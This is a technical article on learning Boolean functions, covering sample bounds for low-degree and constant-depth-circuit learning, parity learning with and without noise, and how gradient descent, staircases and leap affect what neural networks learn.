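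### From n^d samples to log n

For true-or-false targets of exact degree d, there is a much cheaper method. Every coefficient of such a function is a whole multiple of 1/2^(d-1), so an estimate that is off by less than 1/2^d rounds to the correct value. The Chernoff bound then requires

m = 2 · 4^d · ln(2D/δ)

samples, and D appears only inside the logarithm. With 99 per cent confidence, about 440 random examples are enough to find any true-or-false function of degree 2 on 100 bits exactly. For degree 3 the number is about 2,200, and on a million bits it rises only to about 5,800.

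Rounding doesn't work when the target can take any value between -1 and 1, as a rescaled probability can. The low-degree algorithm's bound of n^d log n samples remained the best known for this larger class until 2021, when Iyer, Rao and colleagues lowered the power of n by one. Soon afterwards, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili proved in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) that a number of samples proportional to log n is enough for any fixed degree and accuracy.

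Their algorithm changes one step. After estimating all D coefficients, it sets to zero every estimate whose size is below a threshold. This removes noise, because most of the estimates are mainly sampling noise. It could also lose much of the function's weight if that weight were spread over many tiny coefficients. For instance, the polynomial (x1 + ... + xn)/√n has weight 1 spread over n coefficients that all shrink as n grows, but it is not in the class because it reaches the value √n.

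The Bohnenblust-Hille inequality, which goes back to 1931, rules out such cases for every degree. If f has degree at most d and its values lie between -1 and 1, then

sum of |f̂(S)|^(2d/(d+1)) over all sets S ≤ B^(2d/(d+1)),

where the constant B depends on d but not on n. Parseval's identity is a similar bound with exponent 2. The smaller exponent is what makes the difference, since it penalises spreading the weight over many small coefficients.

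At degree 1 the exponent is 1, and the inequality holds with B = 1. Setting each bit to match the sign of its coefficient (and flipping them all if the constant term is negative) makes the function's absolute value equal to the sum of the absolute coefficients, so that sum is at most 1. Suppose every estimate is within b of the truth and the threshold is 2b. Each coefficient that survives is at least b in size, so there are at most 1/b of them, and their squared errors add up to at most b. Each discarded coefficient is smaller than 3b in size, so the squares of the discarded coefficients add up to less than 3b. The total squared error is therefore below 4b however many bits there are. The number of bits, n, matters only because all n + 1 estimates must be accurate at once, which adds a factor of ln n to the number of samples needed.

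The table compares the two methods for degree 1, a mean squared error of 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence.

| Input bits | Samples, keeping every estimate | Samples, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 127,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 million | 186,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 765 million | 245,000 |

Thresholding has a weaker guarantee than plain averaging on short inputs but a much stronger one on long inputs. On long inputs, it reduces computing time less than it reduces the number of samples, because the algorithm still has to estimate all D coefficients before discarding any.

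*Support-Sensitive Bohnenblust-Hille Inequalities and Local Invariants on Hamming Schemes* (2026) extends Eskenazis and Ivanisvili's argument to strings with more than two symbols. With a suitable version of the Bohnenblust-Hille inequality in place, the proof follows theirs almost line by line.

### How the count depends on the degree

For general d, the bound of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili is a constant times

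(d²/ε^(d+1)) · B^(2d) · ln(n/δ).

At degree 3 and an error of 5 per cent, the factor 1/ε^(d+1) alone is 160,000. The size of B also matters, and in 2021 the best known bound on it, by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, grew faster than any fixed power of d.

In September 2026, Ivanisvili proved in *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* that B is at most a constant times d^27. He adapted a method that Pellegrino and Teixeira had developed for polynomials in complex variables. He splits the bits at random into two groups, so that most large monomials have at least a sixth of their bits in each. Fixing the bits of one group leaves a function of the other group that still has degree at most d and values between -1 and 1. Ivanisvili then compares a weighted sum of the coefficients of f with the same sum for these smaller functions. If M is the largest value the sum can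 take, monomials of 12 or more bits contribute at most 3M/4, and shorter ones contribute at most K · d^22 for some constant K. So M is at most K · d^22 + 3M/4, and therefore at most 4K · d^22. Removing the weights from the sum adds another factor of d^5 to the bound.

Slote, Tseng and Volberg (2026), in *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube*, proved a bound with the much smaller exponent 2.943. An earlier draft had an exponent of 9, which they lowered by choosing the weights more carefully and treating the three lowest degrees separately. With a polynomial bound on B, the factor B^(2d) grows roughly as d^(Cd) for some constant C. The 2021 estimate had an extra factor of about √d in the exponent.

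The number of labels needed must grow exponentially with d. A true-or-false label carries one bit, so m labels can distinguish at most 2^m functions. Any two of the n functions that copy a single input bit disagree on half of the cube, and telling all n apart takes at least log2 n labels. Eskenazis and colleagues extend this to higher degrees with decision trees, which are flowcharts that read one bit at a time. Their trees read the same d - 1 bits on every input, then output one of 2^(d-1) other bits depending on what they read. Every such function has degree at most d, and there are so many choices for the output bits that a learner needs about 2^(d-2) · log2 n labels for large n, even if it can choose the inputs.

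Logarithmic growth in n can also fail when the target is only close to low degree. Weighted majorities have at most a share t of their Fourier weight above a degree of order 1/t², whatever n is. Yet Eskenazis and colleagues show that learning them to a fixed accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to n, because exponentially many weighted majorities differ substantially from one another. The low-degree algorithm can still learn them with its n^d samples.

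### Small error at every input

All of these bounds concern the average error over the cube. Someone who uses the learned polynomial to search for the best input needs a stronger guarantee, since the search may lead to an input where the polynomial is badly wrong. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Let f be the average of n bits, and let the learned function be f minus 0.05 · (x1 + ... + xn)/√n. The root-mean-square error is 0.05 for every n. But once n exceeds 400, every coefficient of the learned function has the wrong sign, so it is largest at the string of all -1s, where f is smallest. For n = 10,000, the learned function equals 4 there and f equals -1.

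With exact labels, learning the function to within ε at every input takes on the order of n^d samples, so the improvement to log n is lost. Van Doornmalen and colleagues prove that random noise in the labels raises this to order n^(d+1), even for a learner that chooses each input after seeing the previous answers. Ordinary least squares on a well-chosen set of inputs achieves this bound. The extra factor of n arises because the estimate must be accurate at all 2^n inputs at once. The largest of 2^n random errors is about √n times a typical one, and reducing it by that factor takes n times as many samples.

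They also study polynomials of any degree with at most s monomials, for s up to n. Learning these takes about ns samples without noise and ns² with noise.

### Constant-depth circuits

Linial and colleagues designed their algorithm for circuits of AND and OR gates, in which each gate may take any number of inputs or their negations. The number of layers of gates, called the depth, stays fixed as n grows, and the number of gates grows at most as a power of n. Computer scientists call this class AC0. An AC0 circuit can depend on every input bit and have the highest possible degree, as the AND of n bits does. The main lemma of the 1993 paper shows that it nevertheless has little weight at high degrees. For a circuit with M gates and depth h, the weight above degree t is at most

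2M · 2^(-t^(1/h)/20).

The proof fixes most of the bits at random. By Johan Håstad's switching lemma, the remaining circuit then very likely computes a function of low degree. If the original function had much weight on large monomials, a good part of that weight would survive, because a large monomial probably keeps many of its bits when the others are fixed. Håstad had used the lemma to show that small circuits of constant depth cannot compute parity. Linial and colleagues point to this as an example of a proof about what circuits cannot do leading to a method for learning them.

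Solving for t shows that a degree of about (20 · log2(2M/ε))^h is enough to reduce the remaining weight to ε. The number of samples is n to that power, which grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than 2^n. The constants are so large that for 1,000 gates, depth 2 and ε = 10 per cent, the required degree is about 82,000, and the bound is useless for inputs shorter than that many bits. Later papers have tightened the bound.

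Eskenazis and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to learn AC0. For depth-2 circuits, a polynomial in the circuit size times log n samples is enough for any fixed error. The computing time does not fall in the same way, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no algorithm learns all of AC0 in polynomial time.

The low-degree algorithm relies on uniformly random inputs, because the monomials are orthonormal only under the uniform average. Furst, Jackson and Smith extended it in 1991 to inputs whose bits are independent but true with different, unknown probabilities. The learner can build a new orthonormal set of products adapted to those probabilities because the bits are independent.

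Learning is harder when the input bits are correlated. Kanade and Mossel proposed a general method in 2015, but it needs basis functions adapted to the distribution, and for concrete distributions it is hard to show that a learner can compute with them. In 2026 Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde, Moitra and Vasilyan gave the first algorithm that learns AC0 from certain kinds of correlated input in quasi-polynomial time, the same kind of running time as the 1993 algorithm. They studied inputs from graphical models, in which each bit belongs to a vertex of a network and interacts directly only with its neighbours. They treat the correlated input as the output of a sampling procedure that runs on independent random bits. If the procedure is simple enough, combining it with the circuit gives another constant-depth circuit, now with independent inputs, so by the 1993 lemma it has a low-degree approximation.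 To turn this into an approximation on the correlated input, a second procedure reconstructs random bits that could have produced that input. Each reconstructed bit depends on only a few input bits, so the degree stays low.

Their construction requires correlations to fade with distance and the number of vertices within a given distance to grow only polynomially, as in a grid. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the growth requirement, so the result covers any network in which each vertex has a bounded number of neighbours, but the interactions must be somewhat weaker. One example is the hard-core model, a random selection of vertices in which no two are neighbours, with a parameter λ that controls how dense the selection is. If each vertex has at most Δ neighbours, for large Δ the new method works for λ up to about 1/Δ, whereas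 the earlier condition allowed λ up to about 2.7/Δ. Both methods assume that the learner knows the distribution of the inputs and sees examples drawn from it.

### Choosing the inputs

None of these methods helps with a function whose weight lies at high degree, such as the parity of 50 bits out of 100. There are about 10^29 sets of 50 bits, too many to test one at a time. A learner that can request the value of f at inputs of its choice can find the large coefficients, whatever their degree, using an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. According to *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022), the algorithm was originally meant for constructing pseudorandom generators for cryptography and has since been used in coding theory and learning.

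The algorithm starts with all 2^n monomials in one group and splits the group according to whether a monomial contains x1. It then splits each part by x2, and so on. After j rounds, the monomials in a group all contain the same subset S of the first j bits and may contain any of the remaining bits. The total squared weight of a group equals the average of

f(y, z) · f(y', z) · χ_S(y) · χ_S(y'),

where y and y' are independent random settings of the first j bits and z is a random setting of the rest. The learner estimates this average by requesting f at many such pairs, and discards every group whose weight is clearly below τ², where τ is the smallest coefficient it wants to find. All the weights together add up to at most 1, so only about 1/τ² groups can survive a round. After n rounds, each surviving group contains a single monomial. For the parity of 50 bits, one group has weight 1 in every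 round and all the others have weight 0.

The learner must be able to choose its inputs, because the two inputs in a pair share the bits in z. Two random strings agree on 50 given bits with probability 1/2^50, so a random sample almost never contains such a pair. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states a version in which the number of requests is about n log n times a power of 1/τ.

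Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned this search into a learning algorithm in 1993. It works for any function whose coefficients have absolute values with a small sum L. The squares of the coefficients smaller than ε/L in absolute value add up to at most ε, so the learner can ignore those coefficients and estimate the rest, of which there are at most L²/ε.

Decision trees are the main example. A leaf is an endpoint of the flowchart, and all inputs that reach it have the same values on the bits along its path. The leaf's indicator polynomial is therefore a product of factors such as (1 + x1)/2 and (1 - x2)/2, and the absolute coefficients of this product add up to 1. So a tree with s leaves and answers of +1 or -1 has L at most s. The AND of 30 bits has degree 30, but its tree needs only 31 leaves. A parity has L = 1, although a tree for the parity of k bits needs 2^k leaves.

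### Training and test inputs from the same distribution

In Valiant's learning model, the inputs may come from any distribution, but the training and test inputs must come from the same one. Servedio defends this condition by comparing the learner to an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah and can't be expected to choose well in a rain forest. Results on learning low-degree functions from random examples usually also require the distribution to be uniform.

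Even under the uniform distribution, a hypothesis with a small average error can be wrong on every input in a small region. For example, the inputs whose first ten bits are all true make up 1/1,024 of the cube, so a hypothesis with an error rate of 0.1 per cent may be wrong on all of them.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d disagree on at least 1/2^d of the cube, so if training leaves out a region smaller than that, enough labels from the rest determine the target. Fixing a single bit leaves out half of the cube, which is too much for any degree above 0. Suppose x1 is always +1 in training and the target is x2. The monomials x2 and x1x2 then have the same value on every example, so the low-degree algorithm with d = 2 gives both a weight of 1. Apart from sampling noise, it learns x2 + x1x2, which is 2 · x2 when x1 = +1. When x1 = -1 the two terms cancel, and the prediction is the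 sign of the remaining noise.

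## Which Boolean functions can gradient descent learn, and does degree decide it?

The learning algorithms described so far work directly with monomials. A neural network instead starts with random weights, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a batch of training examples. When training and test inputs both come uniformly from the whole cube, the role of degree depends on how far the weights move during training. If they barely move, the degree of the target determines how many samples the network needs. If they move further, the network can learn some high-degree functions quickly, while others of the same degree take far longer.

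### Networks with fixed features

The simplest case is a two-layer network. Each neuron in the first layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the input bits, and the second layer outputs a weighted sum of the results. In a random features model, the first-layer weights are random and only the output weights are trained, so training is linear regression on fixed features.

Something similar happens in some very wide networks even when gradient descent trains every weight. Each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so training amounts to linear regression on the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the starting point. These derivatives define the neural tangent kernel. Methods that fit a weighted sum of fixed features are called kernel methods.

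To see why such methods need about n^d samples, suppose the target is a monomial of d bits and the learner does not know which bits. With p fixed features, every function the learner can output lies in a space of at most p dimensions. The features capture a share of each monomial equal to the squared length of its projection onto that space. Because the monomials are orthonormal, these shares add up to at most p. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100, so 10,000 features capture, on average, at most about 6 per cent of such a monomial.

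Adding features does not help if the sample is small. Given m examples, a kernel method outputs a combination of m functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights in this combination. The same counting argument therefore applies with m in place of p.

According to *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), a kernel method needs at least on the order of n^d features and n^d samples to learn any target of degree d that depends on a fixed number of the n input bits, even if the target also contains smaller monomials. Kernel methods can learn monomials of d bits with about n^d samples, as the low-degree algorithm does, so degree determines roughly how many samples these learners need.

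### Finding a parity

A learner needs few examples to identify a parity. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. If the parity covers 3 bits out of 100, the chance that any wrong candidate survives 25 examples is below 0.5 per cent. The difficulty is finding the right candidate without checking every set of bits.

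If all labels are correct, algebra solves this problem for every k. A parity is a sum modulo 2 in the 0/1 coding, so each example gives a linear equation with n unknowns, one per input bit, which are 1 for the bits in the parity and 0 for the others. Gaussian elimination solves m of these equations in about m · n² steps, as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. With 100 input bits, 110 random examples determine the parity more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and solving the equations takes about a million steps. This works even for a parity of 50 of these bits, which is far too many for the low-degree algorithm.

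Gradient descent works from averages over many examples, not from exact equations. The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, describes what a learner can do with averages alone. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between -1 and 1, and receives its average to within a tolerance τ.

Most such queries give almost no information about a parity. The label y is +1 or -1, so q(x, y) can be written as a(x) + y · b(x). Only the second term depends on the target, and if the target is the parity on a set S, the average of this term is the Fourier coefficient of b on S. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients of b add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them exceed τ in absolute value. For all other parities, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer. One query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and the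 learner needs about τ² times as many queries as there are sets of k bits. With n = 100 and τ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 queries for k = 3 and 170 billion for k = 10.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound as on the order of n^k queries at a constant tolerance, whereas about k log n examples would identify the parity. The bound does not cover precise gradients on single examples, which contain more information than a rough average. A specially designed network can use them to emulate any efficient learning algorithm, so Abbe and colleagues limit their claims to "regular" networks, which excludes such designs.

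### Parity with wrong labels

Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because a single false equation can change the whole solution. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, 100 random equations are all correct about once in 170 attempts, so with 100 bits a learner can retry with new equations. With 1,000 bits the chance is about 5 in 10^23.

No efficient method is known for the general problem, learning parity with noise. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) still starts from an algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. That algorithm needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and runs in time polynomial in that number, which is only slightly better than the 2^n steps of trying every parity. A later variant needs little more than n examples but takes longer. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree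 Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem stays hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong.

Knowing that the parity covers only k of the n input bits helps, but the exponent in the running time still grows with k. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* reports that earlier methods, at any noise rate, take time at least proportional to the number of sets of k/2 bits. For 10 bits out of 100, there are 75 million sets of 5 bits, compared with 17 trillion sets of 10. The paper's own algorithm is faster only for noise rates between about k/n and √(k/n), or 0.1 to 3 per cent for 10 bits out of 10,000.

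Cryptographers rely on this difficulty, which Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues call a foundational assumption of the field in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026). The quantum attack that Anthropic reported in November 2026 concerns a different family of problems, certain structured lattices, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

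### Hidden progress

Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can find parities in roughly the time that the statistical query bound allows. They trained networks on fresh random inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, each labelled with the parity of 2, 3 or 4 of the bits. They used 15 network configurations, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and networks with a single oscillating neuron. They combined each configuration with three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples.

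Every combination succeeded in at least 5 of 25 runs at one or more of the four learning rates tested. A run succeeded if the network classified all 8,192 test inputs correctly within 100,000 steps. Transformers, and networks with only k neurons, were less robust and needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, but the power rose for larger n, so these small cases are not enough to determine how training scales.

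For most of a typical run, the loss and the accuracy hardly changed. Then both improved abruptly. Three results suggest that training was not a blind search that ended when it happened to hit the right bits, although such a search could produce the same curve. Some blind searches would succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Blind search would also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons, but the time to success stopped improving beyond a certain width.

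The explanation uses the Fourier coefficients of majority. Suppose a neuron sums all n bits with weight 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Under a loss that rewards agreement with the label, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of χ_S(x) · x_i · h(x), up to sign, where h(x) is 1 when most bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. So h is (majority + 1)/2. If bit i belongs to the parity, x_i cancels one factor of χ_S, and the average is a coefficient of h on k - 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the average is a coefficient on k + 1 bits. Majority's coefficients shrink quickly as monomials grow, so the gradient is larger on the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

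For the parity of 2 bits out of 101, the gradient is about 0.04 on the relevant bits and 0.0004 on the others. A batch of 5,000 examples measures each value to within about 0.01, which is enough to pick out the two relevant bits in one step. For 4 bits, the gradients are about 0.0004 and 0.00001, and the same certainty takes about 50 million examples. For the parity of k bits out of n, the number of examples needed grows as n^(k-1).

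Barak and colleagues used this to prove that two-layer networks learn every parity on an even number k of bits, if the batches have on the order of n^k examples and the weights start at +1 or -1. The proof doesn't cover odd k because majority has no Fourier weight at even degrees. In the experiments, training succeeded under far broader conditions, even with one example per batch, but no one has proved this for ordinary networks.

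To explain the plateau, they analysed a simplified network that splits the input into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit, then computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. On average, gradient descent does not change the weights of the irrelevant bits, while the weight of each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k - 1 relevant weights. If the relevant weights all start at 1, their common value w grows at the rate w^(k-1). For k = 3, w takes 90 per cent of the total training time to grow from 1 to 10, then grows without limit in the remaining 10 per cent. Accuracy stays close to chance until w exceeds the combined effect of the irrelevant bits in its block, which is about √(n/k). The weights therefore improve throughout the plateau even though accuracy does not. In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start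 of training also rose steadily during the plateau.

Networks could also learn from a fixed sample much smaller than n^k if they trained on it many times with a penalty on large weights. They fitted the sample perfectly long before they answered correctly on new inputs, a delay called grokking.

### Staircases and the leap

A parity is hard because none of its smaller monomials correlates with the label. Many functions of the same degree do contain smaller monomials, and gradient descent can use them as intermediate steps. Compare

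x1x2x3 and x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

Both have degree 3 and depend on the same three bits. In the second function, a learner can find the first bit from the monomial x1, and then has to find only one more bit for x1x2 and another for x1x2x3. Such functions are called staircases.

The leap of a function measures how far it departs from a staircase. Put its monomials with non-zero coefficients in some order, and for each one count the bits that no earlier monomial contains. The leap is the smallest value that the largest count can take over all orders. The staircase has leap 1 because the order x1, x1x2, x1x2x3 has counts 1, 1 and 1, although starting with x1x2x3 would give a largest count of 3. The parity x1x2x3 has leap 3. Majority of three has degree 3 but leap 1, because each bit also has a monomial of its own, and the AND of any number of bits has leap 1 for the same reason. The switch function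 of degree 2 has leap 2.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks learn a function of leap L in about n^(L-1) steps of gradient descent, or about n steps if L is 1. In their setting each step uses one new example, so the number of samples equals the number of steps. The computing time is larger by a factor of n, because each step updates n weights per neuron. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

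| Target | Degree | Leap | Samples with a fixed kernel | Samples with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 3 | n³ | n² |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 3 | 2 | n³ | n |
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 3 | 1 | n³ | n |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 6 | n⁶ | n⁵ |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 3 | n⁶ | n² |

The reason is the same as for the simplified network. For a monomial of k bits, the push on one bit's weight is roughly proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other k - 1 bits. With n input bits, these weights start at about 1/√n. For n = 100, a typical starting weight is 0.1, so x1x2x3 gives a push of about 0.01 on the weight of each of its bits, while the monomial x1 gives a push of about 1. Once the weight on x1 has grown to a constant size, x1x2 pushes on the weight of x2 about as strongly as x1 pushed on its own weight at the start. Once the weight on x2 has grown too, x1x2x3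 does the same for x3.

Training then moves from one saddle point to the next. At a saddle point the gradient is close to zero, but some direction still leads downhill, which gradient descent takes a long time to find. The loss stays flat until the network finds the next group of bits, and drops once it has fitted their monomials. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs with a target made of four nested monomials of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned them in that order, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, as predicted from their leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. A fixed kernel would need on the order of n^14 samples for this target.

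Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) found a similar pattern with Gaussian inputs instead of bits in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*. They trained two-layer networks on staircases of one, two and three terms. The loss fell in as many steps as the target had terms, at roughly the times predicted by an equation that tracks only a few numbers. They have no rigorous derivation for the equation, and it works less well for targets on which individual neurons specialise strongly.

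The general claim about leap remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. Their proof limits the size of the weights and mostly covers nested monomials. The conjecture also excludes a negligible set of coefficient values, because an earlier paper had found functions of leap 1 with special coefficients that cannot be learned in n steps. For bits, they proved that any method using only approximate correlations with the label needs on the order of n^L queries, whatever the network.

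Both the experiments and the theory use each example once. Reusing examples should reduce the number needed, and Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the best possible number is then n^(L/2) when L is at least 2.

### Functions of many bits

The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed while n grows. Without this assumption, a function can have leap 1 and still be hard to learn. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a weighted sum of many single bits plus one parity on a large subset of them. The single-bit terms reveal which bits matter, but the network must still build the large parity, which may take very long.

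High leap does not always prevent learning either. The parity of all n bits has the highest possible degree and leap, but there is only one such parity, so the learner does not have to search for the right one. Gradient descent can learn it efficiently if the initial weights are random signs, though perhaps not if they are Gaussian.

For functions of many bits, noise stability also limits what gradient descent can learn. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) studies a benchmark called Pointer Value Retrieval. The first few bits of the input are a pointer that selects a window among the remaining bits, and the label is a function of the bits in that window, such as their parity. The paper proves a lower bound on the error of gradient descent that rises as the target's noise stability falls, which supports a conjecture by the benchmark's designers. The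 result applies to networks that initially treat all input positions alike and are trained with average gradients of limited precision.

Such a network has no information about which input position plays which role, so it must be able to learn the target under every rearrangement of the positions. If most of the target's weight is on large monomials, two random rearrangements are usually almost uncorrelated, and the gradient gives little indication of which one is right.

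With a 4-bit pointer, 16 data bits and windows of length w that wrap around at the end, the parity version has stability 0.95⁴ · 0.9^w at ρ = 0.9. This is 0.66 for w = 2 and 0.28 for w = 10, so the bound becomes stricter as the windows grow. Low noise stability always means high degree, but stability does little to distinguish small targets. At ρ = 0.9, x1x2x3 has stability 0.73 and the three-step staircase (scaled to have total weight 1) has stability 0.81, although their leaps differ greatly.

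Depth matters too. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions whose large monomials are products of smaller ones that also occur in the function. On 8 bits, their main example is a weighted sum of

x1x2 + x3x4 + x5x6 + x7x8, x1x2x3x4 + x5x6x7x8, and x1x2x3x4x5x6x7x8.

On 1,024 bits it has ten such levels, each with a tenth of the total weight. Monomials of 32 or more bits therefore hold 60 per cent of the weight, so no low-degree polynomial approximates the function well, although its leap is only 2.

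Ren and colleagues proved that a network with about log n layers can learn these functions with time and samples polynomial in n. Each layer multiplies a fixed number of monomials found by the previous layers and keeps only the products that correlate with the label. They also proved that a network with a constant number of layers cannot even approximate the function if its activation functions are smooth and its weights are not too large. Such a network is close to a polynomial whose degree is a power of log n, while a large part of the target lies at degree √n and above. Neither result quite describes ordinary practice, because the deep network trains one layer at a time, using a method that adjusts single weights, and the lower bound covers smooth activations such as tanh and GELU but not the common ReLU.

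### Random biases in the input

The hardness of parities also depends on the inputs being exactly balanced. Suppose each bit is independently +1 with probability 75 per cent. The covariance of x1x2x3 with each of x1, x2 and x3 is then 3/16, and its covariance with any other bit is 0. On balanced inputs all these covariances are 0. With the bias, each relevant bit is correlated with the function on its own, so the function has leap 1 in the products adapted to the biased distribution.

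*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) showed that this is typical. The paper considers functions that depend on a fixed number k of the n bits, with the average of each bit drawn at random between -η and η, for some η up to 3/4. With high probability, every relevant bit has a correlation with the target that does not shrink as n grows. A two-layer network can then learn the function with about n² samples, whatever its leap on balanced inputs.

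In their experiment, the target was x1 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6, which has leap 3 on balanced inputs. They trained a network of 512 neurons on inputs of 50 to 175 bits, with η between 0 and 0.5, and repeated each run ten times. On balanced inputs, the error fell quickly as the network learned x1, then plateaued. As η increased, the plateaus faded and training time grew more slowly with the input length n.

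The result does not make parities of many bits easy to learn. The correlation between a k-bit parity and one of its bits can be as small as about η^(k-1), and the number of training steps in the theorem grows as 1/η^(2k+2). For η = 0.5, this factor is 256 for k = 3 but about 4 million for k = 10. Any fixed choice of biases also leaves some targets hard. If the bits have averages μ1, μ2 and μ3, the product (x1 - μ1)(x2 - μ2)(x3 - μ3) has no correlation with any function of fewer than three of its bits. But the target must be chosen to match the biases, and a small change in them makes it easy.

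### Multilayer perceptrons and transformers on parities

The theory mostly concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in a layer receives all outputs of the previous layer. Transformers process the input as a sequence of tokens and learn which positions to attend to. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares the two on parities of half of the input bits. The MLPs had three layers and the transformers three blocks, and both normally trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples. The results are averages over at least five runs.

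With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned the parity on inputs of up to 16 bits, although the examples covered at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. With 80,000 examples, the MLP learned a parity of 11 bits in a 22-bit input. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 bits from 22, so a fixed kernel with the same examples could capture at most 11 per cent of such a parity on average.

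The transformer got worse when it had more data. On inputs of 18 bits it reached these accuracies, first with 10,000 steps for every sample size and then with a number of steps proportional to the sample:

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Proportional number of steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 3,000 | 81.7% | 49.4% |
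| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 10,000 | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 30,000 | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the sample without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it could not even fit the sample. It learned the parity perfectly when given ten times as many steps, so the extra data slowed training but did not limit what the transformer could eventually learn. Increasing the steps with the sample did not entirely remove the slowdown. On 22 bits, training accuracy was 90 per cent with 24,000 examples but 77 per cent with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. At 8,000 examples both step counts are 10,000, so the five-point gap in test accuracy gives an idea of how much results vary between sets of runs.

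Paren then varied the share of correct labels between 60 and 100 per cent. Transformers lost less accuracy than MLPs as the share of wrong labels rose, but more as the inputs got longer. MLPs often memorised the wrong labels. Larger samples widened both differences.

Another test used six parities on separate parts of the input. Five were short and agreed with the label 60 per cent of the time, and the sixth always agreed with it. Trained on 8,000 examples, the MLP and the transformer both fitted almost the whole sample but mostly failed to use the sixth parity when its part of the input had 10 or more bits. Unlimited fresh examples helped the MLP but often hurt the transformer, even with 100,000 training steps.

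Paren did not design the comparison to test which architecture is better. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a lower learning rate and more regularisation, and both were far smaller than today's large models. Both were also trained with variants of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas the leap theory concerns plain gradient descent.

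## When part of the input space is missing from training, which functions still fit the data?

The learners in the previous section trained on inputs from the whole cube, but often some combinations of bits never occur in training. For example, a voting rule learned from a polarised group of voters may later be applied to combinations of votes that never occurred in that group. The seen domain is the part of the cube from which the training inputs come, and the unseen domain is the rest.

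In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study an extreme version of this problem, which they call generalisation on the unseen. The learner fits the target's value at every seen input, so sampling causes no error, and only its error on the unseen domain counts.

### Interpolators

An interpolator is any function on the cube that agrees with the target on the whole seen domain. On unseen inputs, it can take any real value, as a neural network's output can.

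Suppose a polynomial v is zero at every seen input. Multiply v by any function Δ and add the product to the target f. The result, f + Δ · v, is an interpolator, because the added term is zero wherever the training data could detect it. If v is also non-zero at every unseen input, this recipe gives all the interpolators. To reach a particular interpolator g, let Δ equal (g - f)/v on the unseen domain. A suitable v always exists, since we can add up the indicator polynomials of all the unseen inputs, but there is usually a simpler choice:

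| Seen domain | Polynomial that is zero there | What follows on the seen domain |
|---|---|---|
| x1 is always +1 | 1 - x1 | x1 = 1 |
| x1 and x2 are always equal | x1 - x2 | x1 = x2 |
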